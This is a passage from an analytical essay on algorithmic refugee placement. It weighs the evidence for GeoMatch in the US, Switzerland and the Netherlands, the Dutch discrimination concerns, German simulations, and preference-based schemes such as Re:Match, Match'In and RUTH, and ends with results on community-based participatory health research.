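In May 2026 the GeoMatch team replied with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the American records using inverse probability weighting. The team kept only the refugees whom officers had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and checked whether they found work. They gave more weight to people who had been less likely to go to that town, so someone with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty people. This check uses real outcomes and needs no predictions of employment, but few people qualify, and a handful in small towns can change the result substantially. The team therefore also tried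 hybrid methods, which start from the model's predictions and correct them with the real outcomes.

On the 2018 data, inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8), close to the original method's 13.2 points on the same sample. With newer models and a second dataset covering all placements in 2016, the estimate was 4.3 points (−7.0 to 15.7). It dropped to 1.6 points when the team grouped the smallest locations together. Other variants gave much higher figures.

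The reply contains thirty such re-estimates, all positive and ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, though six have intervals that extend below zero. They reuse the same two groups of refugees, so they provide far fewer than thirty independent pieces of evidence. The team concludes that the winner's curse did not produce its original results, and a true effect of zero now looks unlikely. But the main interval on the 2018 data runs from no gain to an increase of more than 80% over the actual employment rate, which is too wide to give a ministry much help in deciding whether to buy the system.

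Even a perfect re-analysis of old records would miss some of what happens when a placement system is in use. Officers may reject its recommendations. The method also assumes that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chances, which is doubtful once the software has learned that cooks do well in a town and keeps sending them there.

### Trials in Switzerland, the United States and the Netherlands

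A randomised trial avoids these problems by choosing at random which refugees the software helps to place, then counting the jobs they get. The 2018 paper called for one. The first pilots, in Switzerland and the United States, began in 2020, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*.

In 2026, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported that matching improved refugees' employment in a double-blind randomised trial in Switzerland. This is better evidence than any backtest. It also counts against a strong version of the argument from knowledge, because the Swiss model used only seven register entries.

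However, the usual Swiss procedure was a weak baseline, because officials never met the refugees. Beating it shows that using seven facts about a person is better than using almost none. It would take a trial that included interviewed refugees to find out whether those facts are better than an interview, or whether an interview would improve on them.

The pilot's American partners included Church World Service, the International Rescue Committee, the US Conference of Catholic Bishops and the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, now called Global Refuge. Helen Pursel, who handled placements at the Lutheran agency, said GeoMatch put everything she needed on one screen within minutes and gave her more time for arriving cases. This is a benefit, but it does not show that GeoMatch helps refugees find jobs. In May 2026, the GeoMatch team was still relying on records of past placements to support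 its claims about employment in the United States.

Meanwhile, refugee arrivals had almost stopped. An executive order suspended the American admissions programme in January 2025. For the fiscal year that began that October, the government set a ceiling of 7,500 admissions, down from 125,000, and reserved most of the places for Afrikaners from South Africa. The Catholic bishops' conference ended its resettlement agreements with the government.

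So few refugees are arriving that placement software has little to optimise, and recruiting enough participants for a trial would take years. The training data are also much less useful, because records of Iraqis, Burmese and Congolese who came a decade ago are a poor guide to where an Afrikaner farmer will find work. A model's estimates are least reliable for people with rare backgrounds.

The Dutch project began in 2021, when GeoMatch's developer, the Immigration Policy Lab (2021), announced plans for pilots in Canada and the Netherlands. Its Dutch partner is the Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA). J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes a planned randomised trial in the Netherlands, with wider use to follow if the tool succeeds. In April 2025 the journalist Evaline Schot sent COA a freedom of information request, *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch* (2025),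 asking for the trial's design, the conditions for stopping it and how often staff accepted GeoMatch's recommendations. COA released the research design and one monitoring report but withheld three earlier ones.

The Dutch trial cannot produce results quickly because it measures success over the first twelve months after a refugee moves into municipal housing, and many refugees wait a long time for a house. For someone who entered the trial in mid-2025, the outcome would be complete in the second half of 2026 at the earliest.

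### The Dutch documents

COA places Dutch status holders, people who have received a residence permit, in one of 35 labour market regions. A municipality in that region must then offer them a home. Until 2016 the distribution followed each municipality's population. Since then, under a policy called *kansrijke koppeling* ("promising match"), COA has tried to place people where their chances of work or study are best. Status holders cannot choose their own placement, as WODC's *Een passende plek voor statushouders* (2024) notes.

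CPB, the government's economic research bureau, found that refugees placed in a favourable region were almost one and a half times as likely to have a job ten years later as those placed in an unfavourable one (NL Times, *Refugees' chance of work increased by better housing division*). CPB thought that analysing large amounts of past data could improve on the advice staff drew from interviews, and COA turned to the Immigration Policy Lab for a tool to do this.

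In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) examined how the project worked in practice. With reporters from the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, they obtained 35 documents through freedom of information requests. They focused on COA's project plan, the lab's 104-page technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte.

The project plan names three partners: the lab, Statistics Netherlands and Deloitte. It lists no refugees, no organisation that represents them, such as the Dutch Refugee Council, and none of the municipalities that would house them. The plan does promise to take refugees' skills and preferences into account. Its measurable goal is to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or a third, which implies a starting rate of about 12%.

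Before GeoMatch, a COA employee interviewed each refugee, recorded "hard" criteria, such as close family and medical needs, and "soft" ones, such as more distant relatives or ties to a region, and then drafted a recommendation. Now GeoMatch produces three suggestions after the interview, the employee may add up to three more, and a separate decision-maker chooses from the list. What a refugee said in the interview can therefore still affect the outcome, but only through the employee's additions. How much it does depends on how often the decision-maker chooses those additions over the software's suggestions, which is one reason Schot was right to ask about acceptance rates.

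The interviews also raise a problem for the training data. If staff have been using refugees' regional ties to place them since 2016, and COA's database does not record those ties fully, past Dutch placements fail the condition that Bansak and colleagues set out in 2018. Some regions may look good for certain refugees because staff sent people who already had contacts there.

The lab excluded refugees who had moved on to a second or third region from the data, because nobody can tell whether a later job is due to the first region or the second. About a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. The difficulty is real, but excluding these people can make a region look better than it is. Suppose COA sends 100 refugees to a region, 20 leave without having found work, and 40 of the remaining 80 get jobs there. The region's record shows 50% employment, although only 40 of the 100 people sent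 there found work in it. Researchers who run trials usually avoid this problem by counting everyone under the place they were first assigned to, wherever they later live.

Alajak and colleagues argue that excluding refugees who moved removes evidence of poor matches and teaches the algorithm to send refugees where they are likely to stay. The first point is partly right. Magnée, in *Investeren in de arbeidsmarktintegratie van statushouders*, found that refugees who move do not go to municipalities with better job prospects, so many moves probably have little to do with work. But they may still reveal another kind of bad match, such as placing a family too far from relatives. The second point does not follow, because a model trained only on people who stayed cannot learn who is likely to stay. By excluding refugees who moved, the lab deleted one of the few signs in administrative records of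 what refugees themselves think of a place.

The Dutch target variable is whether a person had any employment in the twelve months after moving into municipal housing, so a single day's work counts as a success. In its monitor of well-being, Statistics Netherlands counts people as employed if they work at least twelve hours a week for six months.

The lab said its choice would help refugees achieve lasting success, and early work does often predict later work. In the 2018 paper's Swiss data, refugees who had a job at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. But that measure recorded employment on a fixed date, so a day's work in July would not count. Under the Dutch definition, a region with many seasonal picking jobs could outrank one with fewer, permanent jobs. People who had worked in the greenhouses for a summer and spent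 the winter on benefits could have warned the designers about this problem.

### Does the tool discriminate?

The most serious charge in *GeoMatch/MisMatch* is that GeoMatch risks discriminating on protected characteristics, including ethnicity and sex. For each region, the technical documentation ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to the model's predictions. Age and the month and year of assignment are generally near the top, and country of origin, language, sex and marital status also rank highly. Experience in particular industries ranks low, even IT experience around Eindhoven, the country's technology hub. Alajak and colleagues also infer from these rankings that GeoMatch does not match people by skill in any meaningful way.

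These charts don't support so strong a conclusion, because they measure how much an input helped reduce prediction errors within one region, not how much it affects where anyone goes. If person 2 in the two-town example is 58, and her age lowers her chance of work by 0.10 in both towns, her chances become 0.35 in X and 0.05 in Y. The two totals fall from 0.85 and 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.55, so she still goes to X. An input that raises or lowers a person's chances equally everywhere could top all 35 charts without changing any placement.

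The ranking also understates the importance of work experience. GeoMatch splits it into more than ten yes-or-no inputs, one for each industry, whereas age is a single input with dozens of values, and models of this type tend to favour inputs with many values. If only a few refugees have worked on farms, knowing this will also barely improve the average prediction, though it may be decisive for those few. Alajak and colleagues also find it telling that the charts include "male" but not "female". But an input that records whether somebody is male already separates men from women, so a second would add nothing.

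The tool may still discriminate. If employers in one region have long turned away Eritreans, the model will predict that Eritreans will do badly there and recommend placing them elsewhere. An individual refugee might even benefit from that, but the agency would be planning around the employers' prejudice. An impact assessment by the consultancy Berenschot for COA warned that country of birth and language can stand in for ethnic origin or religion. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes one of the disclosed reports as finding "a high risk of discrimination".

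To find out, somebody would need to rerun the placements without the sensitive inputs and see who is placed elsewhere and how likely they are to find work there. Alajak and colleagues recommend research of this kind. In a footnote to the technical documentation, the lab reports a related calculation, which projected that GeoMatch would yield €5.3 million a year in lower benefit spending and extra tax revenue, or €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity.

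About 85% of the projected saving remains without those predictors, so COA has a strong argument for leaving them out. Alajak and colleagues read the difference as a sign that ethnic profiling is central to the business case, but the opposite seems closer to the truth. Nationality and language are a harder case, because the footnote gives no figure for removing them too.

The Deloitte audit found that the lab gave the model more data than it needed. The lab's policy was to include every predictor with a plausible link to employment and let the software ignore the useless ones. This is ordinary practice in predictive modeling, and Alajak and colleagues go too far when they call it a failure of scientific standards. It is harder to defend as a way for a government to handle personal data, because European law requires a reason for each item. COA and the lab also did not give Alajak and colleagues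 the final list of inputs, despite several requests. A refugee cannot learn from GeoMatch's open-source code which facts about her went into the model, although the Immigration Policy Lab (2023) presents that code as proof of its commitment to transparency.

**Women's chances.** According to Utrecht University's account, GeoMatch mainly looks at whichever family member is most likely to find work, usually the man. The scoring formula partly supports this. The couple with chances of 0.60 and 0.20 scores 0.68. A region that raised the husband's chance by 0.10 would lift the score to 0.76, while one that raised the wife's by the same amount would lift it only to 0.72. A gain in his chance counts twice as much as an equal gain in hers because his chance is already higher. If the designers had added up the chances, as Annie MOORE's did, the two gains would count equally. The effect comes from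 the formula the designers chose, so it would remain even if they removed sex from the inputs.

The software compares what each person would lose by going elsewhere. In the two-person example, person 1 has the better chance in X, but X goes to person 2, who is the weaker candidate in both towns. This shows that a region need not go to whoever has even a slightly better chance there, leaving people with poor prospects in poor regions, as Alajak claims.

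The opposite can also happen. Suppose person 1's chances are 0.60 in X and 0.30 in Y, and person 2's are 0.30 and 0.15, so both people's chances are twice as high in X. The highest total now comes from sending the stronger candidate to X and the weaker one to Y. Nobody has published data that would show which pattern dominates among refugees in the Netherlands. The 2018 backtests predicted gains for people with weak prospects as well as strong ones, but those predictions are open to the same doubts as the averages.

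Alajak and colleagues are right about the more basic point that GeoMatch does not look for the best place for each refugee. The developers disclosed this in the 2018 paper, which gives the average over all families as its objective. But COA tells refugees on its website that the system estimates how likely they are to find work in different regions. A refugee could reasonably conclude that she will be placed where her own chance is highest.

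Utrecht University's account describes an algorithm that decides automatically, with human oversight "eliminated altogether", but in the procedure described in the academic article, a person makes the final choice from three to six options. The article makes a more careful criticism, which is that employees cannot see why GeoMatch made a suggestion and so can neither challenge nor explain it. COA and the lab agreed to withhold the charts from employees on the grounds that "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture". The charts would not have explained any single recommendation. An employee facing a disappointed family needs to know how the family's chances compare across regions, and whether GeoMatch passed over the family's best region to leave a place for someone else.

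Alajak and colleagues recommend that COA reconsider the whole project and use such tools, at most, for voluntary guidance, which they say was the designers' original intent. But the 2018 paper proposed GeoMatch for assigning refugees, two years before the Canadian study they cite, so they are mistaken that it began as a tool for nudging immigrants to Canada away from the big cities. Voluntary guidance may still be a good idea.

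Schot and Davidson (2025) gave their article for Follow the Money a stronger title, *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt* ("Big data promises refugees a better chance of a job, but the opposite turns out to be true"). Showing that would require comparing employment among refugees placed with and without GeoMatch. Utrecht University describes the joint investigation as an analysis of confidential documents. The academic article reports no such comparison, and its charts come from a backtest. No Dutch field result supports COA's hope of a four-point rise either.

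Alajak and colleagues relied only on official documents and acknowledge that they spoke to no refugees for their study. They suggest that later researchers ask refugees about relocation and also interview caseworkers, who have seen many cases. WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, has already done part of this work by studying how Syrians and Eritreans who arrived between 2014 and 2017 experienced the housing policy and the places where it put them. GeoMatch learned from records covering the same years and many of the same people, so its designers could compare what refugees reported about a region with what the model predicts for it.

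## Refugee placement with other goals and with refugees' own preferences

GeoMatch and Annie MOORE match refugees to places based on predicted employment. Researchers have simulated what might happen if placements were optimized for refugees' social lives instead. Several small projects in Germany and the United States have asked refugees how and where they want to live.

### The same software with a different target

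Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025), in *Location matching on shaky grounds*, rebuilt GeoMatch's method with German data and ran it once to maximise employment and once to maximise social activity. Their data came from a large yearly survey of refugees drawn at random from Germany's register of foreigners. Germany distributes asylum seekers among its 16 federal states by a quota based on tax revenue and population, which takes almost no account of who they are, so past placements come close to meeting GeoMatch's condition for reliable predictions. The models learned from data on 5,112 people who arrived between 2013 and 2015, and the software then hypothetically reassigned 777 who arrived between 2016 and 2018.

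Employment meant finding work within three years. The measure of social activity combined answers to 18 questions about clubs and unions, visiting people at home and having visitors, sport, volunteering and religious services. A person counted as socially active if her total was above the median for that survey year.

| | Found work | Socially active |
|---|---|---|
| Actual placement | 15% | 28% |
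| Predicted, maximising employment | 31% | about 32% |
| Predicted, maximising social activity | about 20% | about 44% |

In relative terms, maximising employment raised employment by about 98% and social activity by 14%. Maximising social activity raised employment by 28% and social activity by 56%. About 88% of the refugees would go to a different state depending on which outcome was maximised. Under Germany's quotas, however, two unrelated assignments would also differ for roughly nine people in ten. So either the best state for someone's working life is rarely the best for her social life, or the models' assignments largely reflect noise.

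Noise is a real possibility because the models predict poorly. Given one refugee who found work and one who did not, the employment model rated the first as more likely to find work about 65% of the time. The equivalent figure for the social model was 59%, and random guessing would give 50%. The winner's curse can also inflate the gains, mainly for whichever outcome the software is maximising, as in GeoMatch's early backtests. This inflation would produce some of the contrast between 98% and 14% even if every state were equally good for everyone.

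The two groups of arrivals also differed. Of those the models learned from, 21% had found work, against 15% of the people being reassigned, and 35% were socially active, against 28%. A model that predicted the earlier average for everyone would show a gain of 38% in employment and 24% in social activity without moving anyone. The actual models take personal characteristics into account, so the distortion may be smaller. But the side effects, 28% for employment and 14% for social activity, are both below these figures, so the simulation gives little reason to think that aiming at one goal helps with the other. Strasser Ceballos and Kern call it a hypothetical test and do not conclude that algorithmic placement would improve on the German system.

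Researchers, not refugees, chose both measures. The social measure follows earlier academic work and, as Strasser Ceballos and Kern describe it, leaves out contact with people from the same country of origin. Many refugees would disagree with that choice. In the Re:Match pilot, which moved Ukrainians from Poland to Germany, two thirds of participants gave a local Ukrainian community one of their highest scores. The median is also an odd benchmark, because if every refugee in Germany made three new friends, the share above the median might not change.

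### Placements that change the next placements

Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, in *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration*, used the same survey to study how earlier placements affect later arrivals. Their simulation covers 2016 to 2021, and each year runs as follows:

1. New refugees arrive, with characteristics taken from the survey.
2. The simulation assigns them to states, either by the German quota or by a program that maximises predicted employment or predicted social contact.
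3. A model estimates each person's chance of having work and of having regular contact with people from outside their own region of the world. A random draw then decides whether they do.
4. The placements change how many people from each world region live in each state, within a cap, and the new numbers enter the next year's predictions.

Over 100 runs of each version, aiming at employment raised employment by 4.6% and social contact by 1.2% compared with the quota. Aiming at social contact raised social contact by 4.8% and left employment about the same.

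The two studies used the same survey, but the gain was 98% in one and under 5% in the other. Kappenberger and colleagues think the main reason is that they trained one model for the whole country, while GeoMatch's method uses a separate model for each place. The smallest state sample had only 177 people, so a model trained on that state alone could learn a lot of noise. Kappenberger's team also compared simulated placements with a simulated quota, so that differences between earlier and later arrivals could not be mistaken for gains. Much of the 98% gain probably came from the method used to estimate it.

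The feedback mattered most for refugees from Western Asia, the largest group. As their communities grew, their predicted employment fell and their predicted social contact rose. This result depends on the survey, in which refugees in states with larger communities from their own region were less likely to have work. Research in other countries has often found the opposite. Kappenberger and colleagues suspect that German rules tying refugees to a state are responsible, but they admit that Switzerland has similar rules and different results. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, but an effect in either direction would contradict GeoMatch's assumption that one refugee's placement doesn't change another's chances.

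Maximising employment also sent the most promising people to the states with the best labour markets and the least promising to weaker ones. Employment rose by up to 60% in the best states and fell in others, and the gap between men and women widened. In Strasser Ceballos and Kern's simulation, women's employment rose from 5% to 17% and men's from 24% to 41%. Women's rate went from about a fifth of men's to about two fifths, but the gap grew from 19 to 24 percentage points. A ministry could therefore conclude from the same survey either that such software narrows the gap between men and women or that it widens it.

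### A floor under employment

Neither simulation included what any refugee thought of a place. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller proposed a way to combine refugees' preferences with predicted outcomes, which they call a constrained priority mechanism. It honours preferences as long as average predicted employment stays above a floor:

1. The government sets the floor.
2. Refugees rank the places, and the government puts the refugees in an order, for instance by lottery.
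3. The program offers the first person her favourite place, provided that it could still place everyone else in a way that keeps the average at or above the floor. If it could not, it tries her next choice.
4. It does the same for each person in turn.

Refugees gain nothing by lying about their preferences, because a refugee's ranking only affects which of the places still open to her she is given. If the employment floor is zero, refugees choose freely as long as there is room, and if it is set as high as possible, the placement maximises employment.

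In the earlier GeoMatch example, person 1 has a 0.50 chance of work in town X and 0.40 in town Y, and person 2 has 0.45 in X and 0.15 in Y. The employment rule sends person 1 to Y and person 2 to X, for an average of 0.425. If each prefers the other town, giving both their choice lowers the average to (0.50 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.325. A floor of 0.30 on the average allows this, but a floor of 0.40 does not, and both then go to the town they like less.

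In this example, allowing choice reduces only person 2's chance of work, from 0.45 to 0.15, and raises person 1's. The floor sets a minimum for the average, but people can still choose a town where their own prospects are poor.

A high floor can also prevent refugees' knowledge from improving the match. The garage's promise of a job in X raises person 1's real chance there to 0.95, so the true average when both people get their choice is 0.55. A program with a floor of 0.40 would still refuse, because it checks the floor against its own prediction of 0.50.

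Strasser Ceballos and Kern note that the test of the mechanism on refugee placement used simulated preferences. Simulated preferences can't show how much employment real refugees would give up for a place they liked better.

### Re:Match

In 2023, Re:Match moved 78 Ukrainians, in 34 households, from Poland to six German municipalities. The Berlin Governance Platform, a think tank, ran the programme with Pairity, a Canadian organisation that built the matching software, and Salam Lab, a Polish association that recruited the participants. The largest municipality was Düsseldorf, with about 620,000 people, and Rottenburg am Neckar, a town in the south-west, was among the smallest. Half of the households had children, and most of those were headed by single mothers.

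Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Re:Match*. Before each round, municipal officials entered their vacant accommodation and the courses, jobs, childcare and medical care available locally. Interviewers asked the Ukrainians about their backgrounds and had them rate how important 16 services and characteristics of a town were to them. The software ruled out towns that could not house a family or meet its medical needs, scored the others against the family's priorities, and looked for the assignment with the highest total score for the whole group. So Re:Match, like GeoMatch, can deny a family its highest-scoring town for the sake of the others. But the family's own priorities determined the scores, and the family had up to a week to accept or reject its placement.

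Forty-two percent of those offered a match withdrew, and the rate was 60% for households of four or more. Smith and colleagues report that withdrawals had nothing to do with the quality of the match or the size of the town, and that most of the households cited an unrelated emergency. That may be true, but some households may have cited an emergency to decline politely. These people were already safe in Poland, and some had homes and jobs there. Refugees in a camp would probably refuse less often, whatever they thought of the town.

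All participants gave German courses one of their three highest scores. The share was 98% for fast access to private housing, 89% for both job training and the preferred size of town, and 85% for jobs in the person's own field. The average participant put more than eight of the 16 services in this top group, so participants could evidently give several services the same score. Scores like these give the software little information about trade-offs, such as what a mother would give up to be near a friend.

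The software sent 91% of the refugees who cared most about jobs in their field to a town that had such jobs. It did less well on preferred town size (65%), fast housing (50%) and nearness to friends or family (25%). According to the evaluation's summary, the matching satisfied every priority at least half the time, but its chart shows 25% for two of them. The 100% score for German courses means only that the town offered courses at the right level, since some officials could not say whether there was a free place.

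### A year in the matched town

The Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) reports on the participants at least 12 months after they moved. Thirty-two adults answered the survey, a response rate of 68%. Of these, 88% agreed that taking part had been a good decision and 94% would recommend the programme. Fewer (63%) thought their town was still a good match, compared with 58% at six months.

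A difference of five percentage points among 32 people is only one or two answers, so the fit may not have improved. About 15 adults did not reply. The true share of good matches could range from about 43%, if all of them were unhappy with their town, to about 74%, if all were content.

Other results fluctuated in the same way. The share who felt like members of the community was 18% after a month. *From Arrival to Belonging* (Celeste, Ertl and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of 45% after six months. After a year it was 38%. The Berlin Governance Platform describes belonging as stable between the last two surveys, which is fair given the numbers, but the 45% figure had been presented as a success.

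Only about four of the 32 respondents had work, two of them in their own field. This is sobering, given that the programme had sent nine in ten of the people who most wanted such work to towns with openings. More than half of the respondents were in full-time language classes, so a year may be too early to judge. Still, a database record of "employment opportunities" in a town doesn't mean a refugee will find a job there.

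The Berlin Governance Platform compares these results with a national survey of Ukrainian refugees who had been in Germany for about a year. Re:Match participants were more likely to have enrolled in a language course (91% against 75%) and to plan to stay in Germany (57% against 44%). They were less likely to have work (12% against 18%) or permanent housing (69% against 74%). The comparison is loose because Re:Match had screened its volunteers for a genuine interest in moving to Germany, so more of them could be expected to want to stay.

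Satisfaction surveys like these cannot separate the effect of the match from everything else Re:Match did. The organisers arranged the journey, provided a Ukrainian-speaking contact and wrote a guide to each town. They also offered each municipality up to €4,500. A participant in Braunschweig praised the quick paperwork, and a mother of three in Troisdorf was glad that her family had avoided camps and dormitories. Both might have been as happy in any of the six towns with the same help. The organisations that ran the programme also ran the surveys, so participants may have been reluctant to criticise people who had helped them.

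The figures on who stayed have a similar weakness. Of the respondents, 91% still lived in their matched town, and the rest had moved up to 80 kilometres away because they could not find affordable housing. But Ukrainians on benefits can face legal restrictions on moving, and people who had left for Berlin or gone home may have been less inclined to fill in the form.

A randomised comparison would be fairly simple to design. The organisers could give all families the same help, match a random half by their priorities and the other half only by available housing, and ask both groups the same questions a year later. The comparison would need a bigger programme, because with 34 households it would detect only a very large effect. *Why Matching Matters*, an outside assessment by MPI Europe, finds that tools such as Re:Match show promise but lack rigorous evaluation data.

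The surveys were more useful for finding faults. After a month, about a quarter of participants were dissatisfied with the explanation of why they had been matched with their town. Later, many asked for more help with childcare, getting their qualifications recognised and making contacts in the local labour market. A second phase in 2024 moved 59 more people, including more children and more people with special protection needs, which brought the total to 137 people in eight municipalities. In March 2025 the organisers began a successor project. The Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:MatchJob* describes new focus groups and workshops with refugees, municipalities and labour market experts to extend the matching criteria for work. Participants' experience did change what the designers decided to build, but there are no results yet on whether the new project will help anyone find a job.

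### Match'In and RUTH

Participants in Re:Match could turn down a town, while Match'In works within the ordinary German system, in which state authorities allocate asylum seekers to municipalities. The universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) developed Match'In with four federal states from 2021 and tested it with more than 20 municipalities, for adults travelling alone.

According to FAU's *Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* (2024), advisers in reception centres ask asylum seekers about their needs and skills, and municipalities fill in their own profiles. A set of 64 rules then turns each person's answers into a description of an ideal municipality, and the software ranks the real ones by how closely they match it. Asylum seekers can give double weight to one of seven areas, such as work, health or social ties. Staff make the final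 decision.

This method normally keeps a record of earlier cases and reuses their solutions. Match'In does not store its placements in this way, so if ten people with similar answers do badly in the same district, the software will still recommend that district to an eleventh.

Strasser Ceballos and Kern also point out that asylum seekers know which municipalities are taking part and may adjust their answers to get the one they want. Someone who hopes to join a friend in Wuppertal might claim an interest in whatever she thinks Wuppertal offers. The constrained priority mechanism avoids this by asking people to rank the municipalities directly, but then the designers learn less about what people need from a town.

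*Match'In* (Bendel, Euler and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper published in English in April 2025, evaluates how the procedure worked in the participating states and what using a digital tool means for allocation. The main conclusions, as summarized in FAU's *"Match'In" Pilot Project* (2025), are that the procedure works within the normal allocation process, can take about 60 criteria into account, and is broadly accepted by the people and institutions involved. Municipalities especially welcomed being asked. These findings are useful to a state considering the tool, which needs to know whether its staff could operate it.

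The summary also concludes that Match'In places people better than a mostly random system, on the grounds that different municipalities suit different people. Municipalities may well differ in this way, but the software improves on chance only if its 64 rules match people with the ones that suit them. To test that, researchers would have to follow people placed with and without Match'In and ask how they were doing. A second phase of the project runs until 2027.

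In the United States, HIAS's matching system RUTH considers sponsors' priorities as well as refugees' preferences. Alexander Teytelboym, one of its developers, gives two reasons for considering refugees' preferences in the Oxford Department of Economics' *Innovative algorithm helps Ukrainian refugees find new homes*. He thinks people are more likely to thrive where they prefer to live, which a study could test. He also observes that citizens make almost all choices this important themselves, and asks, "so why shouldn't refugees?", which is a version of the argument from authority.

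The same article describes Max and Yuna, a young couple from Odesa who were among the first to use RUTH. They asked for the New York area because Yuna, an opera singer, had one acquaintance in America, a singer at the Metropolitan Opera. They now live on Long Island. An employment model trained on nationality, age and education could not have taken this acquaintance into account, but one happy couple is not enough to show that RUTH works better than other methods.

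### Preferences, criteria and local knowledge

These projects all asked refugees what they wanted, but they differ in how much refugees could influence the questions. They made less use of what refugees know about living in particular towns.

Re:Match's organisers held workshops and focus groups with displaced Ukrainians and with the cities. Global Compact on Refugees' *Re:Match*, an account submitted by the project's coordinator, states that both groups "were consulted" on the criteria, the matching process and the information materials. Consultation still left the organisers to decide the final list, and the published accounts do not identify which of the 16 items came from refugees. Any thoughtful official might have listed childcare and Orthodox churches. The item on feminist organisations looks more like a particular person's suggestion, although only 7% of participants gave it a high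 score.

In Match'In, some refugees joined focus groups and others tested the questionnaires before the pilot began. According to a Match'In (2024) presentation, the team chose its criteria from the research literature, its own experience and discussions with practitioners, and asked experts which were "must haves". This is a sensible way to keep a questionnaire short, but it could exclude something refugees care about a great deal because professionals didn't think it was essential.

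In both projects, officials described the towns. They know how many flats are free and which courses exist. Refugees who arrived earlier could add whether the German course has a five-month waiting list and which landlords reject applicants with foreign names. Re:Match did draw on lived experience by having trained Ukrainian staff who had themselves been displaced conduct its interviews. It could also have asked refugees already living in the six towns to correct the officials' entries, at little cost.

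### Choosing a town one has never seen

One objection to asking newcomers is that they know very little about the places on offer, and Re:Match provides some evidence for this. At first, 46% of participants ranked a large city first, although 34% ranked it last, and small towns were the least popular choice overall. Many told interviewers that small German towns would lack the services they needed. They did not know how good the trains were, or that housing might be easier to find in a smaller place. Choosing a large city could therefore make it harder to get the flat they wanted.

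Smith and colleagues changed the interviews so that staff explained these things before people stated their preferences. One family from Kyiv had wanted a large city but went to Rottenburg, where they took trains to neighbouring towns much as they had taken the metro at home. "Even a small city can meet my needs," one of them said later. But after a month, 28% of those surveyed would still have preferred another town, mostly Düsseldorf, so some people's wish for a big city did not come from a misunderstanding.

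The objection applies strongly to asking people to rank unfamiliar towns without help, but much less to asking what they need. A mother may never have heard of Salzgitter, but she knows that her son uses a wheelchair and that she cannot work without childcare. Re:Match therefore had families describe their needs and officials describe the towns. Town size caused trouble because participants used it to guess at facts that officials could have given them.

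Informing people can turn into steering them. Places in large cities were scarce, so staff had to fill places in small towns, and the same staff explained the advantages of those towns to refugees. What they said was true, but it also helped them fill those places. Refugees who already live in a town would have less reason to promote it, and could answer questions that an arrival guide does not cover.

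Predictions from administrative records could also help, if the family saw them before choosing. Person 2 in the example may want to live in Y without knowing that her predicted chance of finding work is 0.15 there and 0.45 in X. Someone should tell her, and add that the figures are averages for people like her and could be wrong in her case. She may then change her mind, or explain that her sister lives in Y and will look after the baby, in which case the 0.15 was probably too low.

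## Trials and reviews of community-based participatory research

Health researchers have measured the effects of involving affected people far more often than researchers in refugee placement or AI have. They were already used to running trials, and many study the same outcomes, such as smoking, weight and infant deaths, so they can pool their results. *Partnerships, Processes, and Outcomes* (Ortiz, Nash and colleagues, 2020) reports that community-based participatory research (CBPR) arose partly in response to studies that had abused communities of colour and often never returned the data to them. Funders also encouraged participation, and the US National Institutes of Health later took up community engagement to reduce health inequities and bring more people from minorities into research.

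Ortiz and colleagues found 100 reviews of community-based participatory research from 2005 to 2018. Only one was a meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines the results of other studies) of what makes partnerships succeed. There is much more evidence on whether participatory programmes work than on why they work.

### One project from question to publication

Community Partners in Care was a trial of depression care in two poor areas of Los Angeles. Barceló, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sector Assessment and Client-Perception of Social Need at Long-Term Follow-Up*, describe how community members took part at most stages:

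1. The researchers chose Hollywood Metro and South Los Angeles because need was high and the university already had partners there. About three quarters of the clients in the study had incomes below the poverty line.
2. With community input, the team put together a toolkit for recognising, referring and treating depression. The 95 participating programmes included clinics, homeless services, senior centres and churches.
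3. The team randomly assigned the programmes to two ways of using the toolkit. Some received it with training and worked separately. Others met over 18 months to review their progress and plan together.
4. Community members asked for questions about housing and other social conditions alongside the clinical measures. When the six-month results showed changes in the risk of homelessness, they pressed for more questions, including how satisfied clients were with their lives and whether they had received the help they felt they needed.
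5. The researchers took their findings back to community partners, who suggested testing whether people whom an agency had asked about a need were more likely to report one.
6. Members of Healthy African American Families II, a local community organisation, were among the authors of the resulting paper.

The added questions were informative. After three years, 28% of clients had an unmet need for help with housing, but only 21% said that any agency had asked them about housing. The severity of a client's depression did not predict unmet housing needs, so a depression score could not have replaced the housing question.

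### How large the effects are

The largest pooled estimates come from O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*. They screened 9,467 studies and included 131 controlled trials, 113 of them from the United States. The programmes covered topics such as breastfeeding, drug use, obesity and heart disease, and community members had helped to identify the need, design the programme or deliver it.

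The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. An effect of 0.33 means the average person in a programme did better than about 63% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.16 means they did better than about 56%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| Outcome | Trials | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
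| Health behaviour, such as diet or smoking | 105 | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 83% |
| Health itself, such as weight or cholesterol | 38 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.27 | 81% |
| Confidence in being able to change | 20 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 | 96% |
| Feeling supported by others | 7 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.65 | 86% |

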